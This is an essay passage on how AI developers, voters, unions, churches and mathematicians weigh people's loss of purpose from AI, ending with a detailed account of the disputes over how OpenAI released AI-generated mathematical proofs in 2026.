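A concern becomes a rule only when someone can tell whether the company has broken it. For example, a laboratory might promise that before releasing a system able to replace most members of a profession, it would pay for an independent study of how those workers were likely to fare. If the expected loss exceeded 0.3 points of life satisfaction and no lives depended on the system, the laboratory would sell it only as an assistant for the first two years. Outsiders could check whether the laboratory had kept this promise. Neither Amodei's essay nor OpenAI's policy of releasing systems in steps contains such a rule about people's loss of purpose.

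Some AI companies have said they will pay meaningful commercial costs to stop their models from contributing to bioterrorism, which Amodei finds encouraging. It is much easier to agree that nobody should help a terrorist make a virus than to agree on how many translators' careers a cheaper program is worth. That may explain why developers have written rules about bioterrorism but have only expressed concern about job losses. It may also be that displacing workers is a large part of what their customers are paying for.

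### Asking the public

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build and control it safely, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it. They included five Nobel laureates, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Donald Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

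*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reproduces the statement's preamble. The preamble's list of concerns begins with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", goes on to losses of freedom, dignity and control, and ends with possible human extinction.

The first of the two conditions for lifting the prohibition is about safety. Scientists could be certain that a superintelligence was safe and controllable even if it could make everyone's work unnecessary. Obsolescence could therefore keep the prohibition in place only through the second condition, if enough people objected to it. This division of labour is sensible because scientists have no special authority on whether being needed matters.

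The statement does not define strong buy-in. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports the results of an American poll published alongside the statement. Sixty-four per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not quite show that, because some of that 95% may be undecided. The 64% figure is also about safety, so it does not show how many people would still object to a safe superintelligence that gave everyone a good income but left them nothing useful to do.

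Opposition to being replaced has become a political cause. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, carers and companions and then in most jobs. Unions for teachers and actors, Christian organisations and campaign groups from the left and right support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), its 34 principles fall under five themes, including "protecting the human experience". That theme comes closer to addressing human obsolescence than most safety policies do.

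On 15 September 2026, the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, attended by several hundred people. According to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders warned that whole professions could disappear, tens of millions of people could lose their jobs and the young would struggle to find work. He wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and he had already announced a bill with the same aims. Bannon thought Congress would be too slow and called for executive action. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day.

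The other speakers included a former Anthropic researcher who had resigned over safety, a mother whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, several union leaders and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco (Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*). Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, asked politicians to make safety as important as innovation. A coalition with such varied complaints can probably win more votes than one concerned only with the loss of purpose. But a government that agreed to a pause could satisfy many of these speakers without addressing obsolescence, and it might end the pause as soon as the systems seemed safe.

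In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei doubts that politics can keep up with AI, and compares political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If he is right, developers will make many decisions before any legislature does. That gives governments a reason to start early, but it is a poor reason for a company to treat the lack of a law as permission, especially if the company could wait.

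### Churches, unions and towns

Religious leaders have been more willing than developers to treat work as valuable apart from its pay. Pope Leo XIV said shortly after his election in May 2025 that AI raised new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. He took his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights during the Industrial Revolution. According to MIT Sloan, he has challenged people to use AI in ways that respect workers' dignity and rights. *Labor Day Statement 2026* (Fabre, 2026), written for the American bishops, calls work "a form of participation in God's creation".

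If work is valuable as participation, it might keep that value even when a machine could do it better. A carpenter who makes a table by hand is still creating something. The bishops' view would then support making sure everyone can work, which does not require holding back the machine. But Fabre's statement is mainly about people who face low wages, insecure jobs and slow hiring, and they lose income and purpose together.

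Other Christians are already planning for a world where people no longer need to work. Together for the Common Good's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a report on a lecture in May, concludes that churches should build communities of belonging and meaning for a time "when economic necessity no longer organises daily life". Churches may be well suited to this because they already offer regular meetings, shared purpose and ways to help other people, which are much of what Jahoda thought a job provides besides pay. They would be less help to people without a faith.

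Unions have sometimes limited the use of machines directly. In early 2025, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract with their employers. It keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and lets employers introduce partly automated equipment only with job protections. Like a temporary delay, the contract restricts use without stopping anyone from inventing an automated crane, and both sides can reconsider when it expires in 2030.

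But the dockworkers won these terms because they had closed the ports for three days the previous October and could have done so again, not because they had shown that their loss exceeded the gains to everyone else. Freelance translators might suffer more from being replaced, but they have no similar leverage. If bargaining power decides who keeps their role, the protection will go to people who can disrupt the economy, and nobody can do that once their work is unnecessary. Importers and shoppers, who pay for slower ports, also had no part in the negotiations.

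Driverless taxis have raised a similar dispute in Boston, where city councillors proposed in 2025 to require a human safety operator in every driverless vehicle. Unions that represent drivers supported the idea. The rule would make sense as a safety measure for as long as an operator made accidents less likely. If the cars eventually became safer without one, the rule would preserve a job in which a person sits and watches a machine. The driver would keep her pay and some of her daily routine, but probably little of her pride in driving well. Passengers would pay higher fares, and some of them might be blind people whom drivers often refuse to pick up because of their guide dogs.

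A negotiated arrangement can be less crude than a ban. MIT Sloan describes an agreement between Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company, and an alliance of unions to set up a joint task force on AI. Executives and union leaders will deal with AI vendors, and front-line staff can suggest how AI might improve their jobs and the services they provide. Pathologists in such a group could identify which slides they would happily give up and which ones trainees need to learn from. This would give their employer some protection against losing skills it still needs. However, a task force cannot make the work necessary again after a machine has learned to do all of it.

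Some communities have voted on the data centres that house AI. According to The Nation, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed America's first referendum against data centres in April 2026. Maine's legislature approved a statewide ban that month, though the governor vetoed it. These votes show that the public can reject data centres, but they protect people's roles only very indirectly. The replaceability argument applies to towns as much as to laboratories, because a company can build its data centre in the next state and sell the same model to Port Washington's employers.

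### People who have no vote

The poll, the contract and the referendum each gave only some of the affected people a say. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If American voters blocked superintelligence to stay needed, they would also be choosing for people elsewhere who might have wanted its benefits, and people elsewhere could lose their roles without a vote if Americans allowed it. A system trained in California can replace a call-centre worker in Manila, and she has no representative in either place who can do much about it.

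*The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by someone who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, argues that without a global consensus everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. Requiring the consent of most of the world's population, as Haggstrom demands, would deal with part of this problem, but it would be extremely slow, and no institution exists that could hold the vote.

Waiting for consent is harder on some people than on others. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn point out that people who care about their own or their family's survival may judge a path to superintelligence largely by whether it would get there in time to save them. A patient with a fatal illness cannot wait ten years for an international agreement, as a healthy voter can. People who live far from any hospital also have different interests from hospital workers who might lose their jobs. If nobody in a woman's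 district can read her biopsy, a machine that reads it does not replace a pathologist she had.

An ordinary majority vote would not protect these people. In a country of fifty million adults, the 1,000 people whom the kidney disease will kill this year have almost no influence on the result, however much is at stake for them. If the objection to withholding a cure is sound, it holds even if 90% of voters would withhold it to preserve their doctors' work. So a public vote should decide only among options that do not leave people to die to preserve others' sense of purpose. It could properly decide whether a city keeps human taxi drivers or whether schools use AI teachers, because nobody's life normally depends on the answer, though those who are outvoted may still have a fair complaint about what they lose.

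It seems better to guarantee the people who would lose their roles a hearing and a say in how the change happens than to require their consent. They know best what the work means to them, and a procedure that ignored them would be unjust. But requiring their consent would give every profession a veto over its own replacement, and a few of those vetoes would keep poorer people from getting a service they cannot currently afford. Developers sometimes grant a hearing and a say without being legally required to, as OpenAI did when it changed how it released its mathematical proofs.

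Superintelligence is harder to fit into any such scheme, because the system that could find new cures may also make everyone unnecessary. Many who signed the statement believe people would not have to choose between cures and being needed. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wants powerful AI tools that help to cure diseases but considers autonomous machines smarter than humans "completely unnecessary". If such tools could deliver most of the cures, a majority could refuse superintelligence with little harm to the sick. Otherwise, patients in every country would miss out on cures because the majority wanted to be needed, and most of those patients would never have been asked.

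## How AI proofs in mathematics were released in 2026

Mathematicians got that kind of hearing for their objections in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's models began solving the best-known open problems in their field. OpenAI kept solving them, but within seven weeks it had changed how it released the results. The proofs had no medical use, so delaying them would not have caused deaths, and few of the objections were about pay.

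### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, for instance because its speed grows without limit at some point. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began work on it on 1 September and announced a week later that an internal model had proved that such a breakdown can happen. *No. 025* (Torres, 2026), a digest of news about AI in science, reports that 10,000 AI agents working at once took 88 hours to produce the proof. The proof covers fluids acted on by an outside force, and a computer has checked it in Lean, a language for verifying proofs.

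A dispute over credit started the same day. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, published an account of a call with OpenAI on 6 September. According to Torres's summary, Buckmaster said OpenAI had proposed that he write up the result as sole author, leaving out Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. He also asked whether private sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had influenced the proof. Two other mathematicians, Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun, believe that an earlier OpenAI proof drew on their conversations with ChatGPT.

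### The declaration

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). More than 7,000 other people signed it within a week. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The main goal of mathematics is understanding. Solving problems is a tool for reaching it and a rough sign of having done so.
2. Understanding grows through students and ideas, and both need time and contact between people to develop.
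3. AI companies often announce solutions in a rush, before anyone has written them up properly, picked out the new methods or cited earlier work.
4. If no mathematicians are willing to develop the machines' ideas and connect them to the rest of the subject, the human chain that passes mathematics on will break.
5. So the companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, even when the solutions are correct.

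The signatories accept that AI could speed up real mathematical study. They think the outcome will depend largely on "the decisions of the humans in control of this new technology", but they do not ask the companies to stop or make any other specific demand. One signatory, Terence Tao, had called in March for weighing the human costs of AI. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier.

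The third premise is about how companies release proofs, and the companies could change that. The fourth is harder to deal with, because it depends on whether mathematicians will want to spend their careers explaining what machines have found.

### Mathematicians, mathematics and credit

When AI solves an open problem, a mathematician can lose something even if mathematics is not harmed. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes spending a couple of years of graduate school on how quickly the chance of winning a certain kind of game falls when the players must win many copies at once. In 2016 he proved part of what he wanted, and the rest remained one of his favourite problems until AI solved it. He writes that the struggle taught him "I could solve hard problems that (some) people cared about", and that he would not trade the experience for anything. He still has that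 experience, and the subject now has a better theorem. But he has lost an open problem he loved, and a student starting today cannot learn the same lesson by working on that problem.

Mathematics can also be harmed when no individual mathematician is. If well-paid researchers enjoyed collecting machine-made proofs but never explained them to students, they might all be content, yet within two generations hardly anybody would understand the subject. Conversely, if AI systems wrote excellent textbooks, more people than ever might understand number theory, although none of them had discovered any of it.

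Complaints about credit are a separate issue. If OpenAI used Buckmaster's or Thom's unpublished ideas without acknowledgement, that would be wrong even if the company employed only human mathematicians. It would also be nearly the opposite of obsolescence, because the AI would still have depended on human mathematicians' ideas.

András Juhász complained of a confusion between mathematicians' fears for their jobs and the aim of research. The declaration largely avoids it, since it never argues that mathematicians deserve to be the ones who solve the problems. For the same reason, much of the harm it describes is not an obsolescence cost. Engineers and scientists who use mathematics would suffer if nobody understood it any more, and a developer should count their loss separately from Yuen's.

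### Replies to the declaration

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but he objects to the letter's first premise in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026). He writes that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, others want to understand in order to solve problems, and many are somewhere in between. He does not want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament is wrong.

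Gowers' objection weakens the declaration's argument about mathematics but suggests that some mathematicians have lost more than the declaration implies. Someone who mainly wants to understand a problem can study the machine's proof, but someone who mainly wants to solve it has lost the chance. Gowers has had a related experience. His group in Cambridge was trying to get computers to prove theorems by working out how people do it, and language models learned to prove them without the group's insights. He still finds the project interesting and valuable, but it has lost one of its main motivations.

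Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the standard of understanding to change, as it has before. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He adds that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. Nguyen compares the prestige of solving hard problems to the skill of finding a ship's longitude, which he says nobody misses now that satellites do it.

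His example of the long proof is a good one, though somebody understood each part of that proof when it was written. The comparison with longitude is less helpful, because sailors wanted to know where they were and did not care about the method once they had a better one, while the signatories' whole case is that mathematicians want more than the answer.

The economist Joshua Gans calls the declaration a "journey is the point" argument. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026), he finds it puzzling that people who valued the journey offered prizes for solutions. Mathematicians had worked on Navier–Stokes since the 1850s, so he expects that they had already gained most of the benefits of trying. When Grigori Perelman, a recluse, solved another of the Millennium problems in 2002, nobody published a lament, and mathematicians awarded him the Fields Medal. People can also still work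 on a problem after someone else has solved it.

Perelman solved one problem, and his colleagues then had years to study the solution. A machine that solves hundreds leaves much less time for each. Gans' last point is stronger, and a story Gowers tells about his childhood partly supports it. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote down the gaps between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the gaps between those (12, 18, 24), and saw that the second list rises by 6 each time. He did not prove the theorem, but he later understood such sequences much better because he had found them himself. Euler had settled the case of cubes two centuries earlier, which did Gowers no harm, but Gowers did not know about Euler's work. Gans concedes that people find it hard to pretend a problem is still open.

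Tyler Cowen, another economist, expects the outcome to depend more on how well mathematicians adapt than on the companies' decisions (*The mathematicians rebel against AI*, Cowen, 2026). He sees nothing to prevent mathematicians from giving jobs, pay and status to people who explain what a machine has proved. He also warns against counting only the losses that people can already see, since he expects AI to bring economics enormous benefits that economists cannot yet foresee. He admits that the prospect disturbs him, because much of his own status depends on a way of thinking that AI may replace.

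Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher whose reply appeared alongside Nguyen's, makes a similar point more sharply. He argues that universities spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they published, so it is strange to blame machines for producing them very efficiently. He thinks 25 Fields medallists could have used their influence to change those rewards.

Cowen and Doğan are right that mathematicians control who gets hired and promoted. That control could protect explanation as a career, along with much of the field's status system. But hiring committees take years to change their habits, and in the meantime the companies decide how many results to release.

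Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who works on the stability of black holes, denies that the proofs make mathematicians obsolete. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), he argues that the creative core of mathematics is inventing concepts, and that mathematicians prove theorems to check what they have found. Niels Henrik Abel showed that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why, using the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have almost forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's idea transformed algebra. Klainerman sees no evidence yet that AI can do what Galois did.

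Klainerman criticises Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist, for predicting that AI will be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Klainerman thinks such confident forecasts are demoralising young mathematicians. That may well be true, but it doesn't make the forecasts wrong. Relying on Klainerman's distinction means betting that machines which have just learned to prove what generations of mathematicians could not will be much slower to learn the next skill.

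### Hundreds of results in one day

On 21 September, OpenAI revealed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, but it did not give the details. This was particularly bad for doctoral students, who could not tell whether OpenAI already had a solution to the problem they were working on.

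The same day, nine scholars from universities and research institutes in Europe and the United States announced the advisory group, known as AGMAI, which has the support of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of them about forming a board, but they set up an independent group instead. Gowers is a member, as is Martin Hairer, who signed the declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that OpenAI does not pay the members and that they have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public.

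AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. If laboratories get results this way anyway, the paper says they should release them as soon as possible, in archives that no AI company controls. It also asks them to cite earlier work, write readable proofs, publish the prompts and costs, and disclose how many comparable problems the model failed to solve. Finally, it says laboratories should pay for the work of understanding the proofs but let existing non-profit institutions decide how to spend the money.

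The request for speed is consistent with the declaration's complaint about haste. Once a laboratory has a proof, keeping it secret does not make the problem open again, and other people keep working on it without knowing that somebody has the answer. An open problem has to be protected before anyone runs the model on it, as the group's opening request would do.

OpenAI published its results on 6 October. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems in the release, out of about 4,000 the model attempted. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved. It supplied complete Lean proofs for 42%, but nobody outside OpenAI had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues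 very roughly estimated to cost $100 to $1,000.

OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice, and it promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results. But it released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and used its own page on the code-sharing site GitHub instead of an independent archive. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that the advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

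The Association for Human Mathematics, which mathematicians had launched the previous month, was much harsher. AHM's *Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) calls the release "a demonstration of power", urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and complains that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Srinivasa Ramanujan about his strange new identities. The joke is fair, since nobody needs permission to prove a theorem. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but is sure that people who understood the ideas in all of them could do many new things, some useful.

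### Three results, three strategies

OpenAI changed its approach again on 26 October, when it announced only three results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding. The company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study the results, and the shepherds recommended a different strategy in each field. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese report based on interviews by The Verge, describes the strategies and the reaction to them.

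OpenAI published everything at once and left researchers to organise themselves, a strategy that came closest to what AGMAI had asked for. The result settles the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions. The conjecture concerns how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. Hong Wang had won a Fields Medal earlier in the year, partly for proving the three-dimensional case. Brendan Hassett of Brown University thought that having several groups around the world work on results would help researchers learn to use the new tools.

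In computer science, OpenAI was to set up an outside group to interpret the result. The result disproves the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption that certain problems cannot be solved much faster than by trying every possibility. The main worry was who would choose the group. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, said that the big laboratories already have enough power without deciding who takes part. He considered a selection process but admitted that it would probably pick the same eminent people. He then asked why OpenAI could not release proofs immediately and also provide a group of experts to explain them.

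In physics, OpenAI published nothing at first and let a committee decide how to release the proof. The proof shows that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical basis of the theory of the strong nuclear force, exists in a mathematically exact sense, but it leaves open the "mass gap" half of another Millennium problem. The day before the announcement, AGMAI had warned that giving selected people early access would use their prestige, favour some researchers over others and cause needless delay. After the announcement, it called for immediate publication. OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean proof, and because that was now complete, AGMAI saw "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further" (quoted by theHigherGeometer, 2026, on a social network for mathematicians).

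The committee held the proof for another month. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), its five members report that the check was worthwhile. A computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but not that its theorem is the one the company announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the company had constructed Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. The members also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work. They still favour a short, fixed delay in such cases, but decided that the group applying a policy of delay should not also set that policy. On 25 November they released all remaining material, marked as unassessed.

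The committee found faults, but it could have looked for them just as well after publication, with more people helping. It eventually chose to publish the proof with a warning, which it could have done on the first day.

Constantin Kogler of the Institute for Advanced Study preferred three results to several hundred, but saw no reason to show them to a few famous scientists first. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford thought every option would annoy somebody and that the aim should be to find the least controversial. In early November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) argued that the company's lack of transparency was still causing problems two months after its first advances. Xiaoyu He of Georgia Tech thought OpenAI was making a show of responsibility while avoiding the real issue, which was that AI was rapidly solving fundamental problems without human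 contributors and producing proofs that people could hardly read.

### What a better release can and cannot do

The loss of attribution is probably the easiest to reduce. A laboratory can have its models search for earlier versions of an idea, and outsiders can check the references, as the physics committee did. It is harder to determine whether a model learned from someone's private conversations. Klainerman proposes a university consortium that would offer researchers powerful AI with enforceable guarantees that nobody will exploit their unpublished ideas. That would protect future work but would not resolve Buckmaster's or Thom's complaint.

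A slower pace also gives people time to digest the results. Mathematicians can hold seminars on three proofs, but not on 372. But if the laboratory keeps solving problems at the old speed and publishes only a few of the proofs, it will accumulate secret ones, and doctoral students will again be unable to tell which problems are open.

Problems used to train students need a different kind of protection. A laboratory could publish a list of problems it will leave to students and not run its models on those problems. This might work for a while, but OpenAI says it is working to release the model that produced the October results. Anyone, including a student who was stuck, could then run it on a reserved problem.

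However AI proofs are released, people will know that a machine can do the work. A student who spends three years on a theorem will know that three hours of computing might have been enough. She can still achieve something difficult, which on some theories of achievement is valuable in itself, but she can no longer believe that the proof depended on her. Keeping every proof secret would preserve that belief only by deceiving her, and only until another laboratory published. Stopping the testing of advanced problems on internal models, as AGMAI requested, would have done the most for students like her. OpenAI declined, saying in October that it was important to continue such tests.

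For now, mathematicians are still needed to interpret the proofs. The physics committee's work was really needed, because without it people might have believed that the original formal theorem proved more than it did. But this role could shrink quickly. AGMAI wants laboratories to have their models write proofs with friendly introductions and clear statements. Better explanations would be good for mathematics, but each improvement will leave less for human interpreters to do.

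The methods of weighing losses described earlier would have given OpenAI the following advice.

| Method | Advice on the proofs |
|---|---|
| Adding up life satisfaction | Delay a proof if the delay spares mathematicians more than it costs the people waiting for the result, which is likelier when the result has no practical use yet. |
| Bostrom's timing models | Take the loss of purpose seriously, because proofs that save no lives affect only the quality of life. |
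| Gradual deployment | Release a few results at a time, so that universities can change how they train and reward mathematicians. |
| Option value | Leave some famous problems alone for now, because nobody can make a solved problem open again. |
| Transformative choice | Ask mathematicians today what would count as failure, and ask them again in ten years. |
| Self-respect and contributive justice | Pay people to interpret the proofs, so that they keep a useful part in the subject. |
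| Minimum thresholds | Publish, but support anyone whom the loss pushes into isolation or despair. |
| Contractualism | Treat a student's loss of her thesis problem as a stronger complaint than any one reader's curiosity, and never use a person's unpublished work without credit. |
| A parliament of moral theories | Solve the problems that have practical uses and reserve some of the others for people, in a single agreement. |
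| Replaceability | Seek a common rule with other laboratories, because one company's restraint might delay the proofs only briefly. |
| Public decision-making | Give mathematicians a say in how the results come out, but not a veto. |
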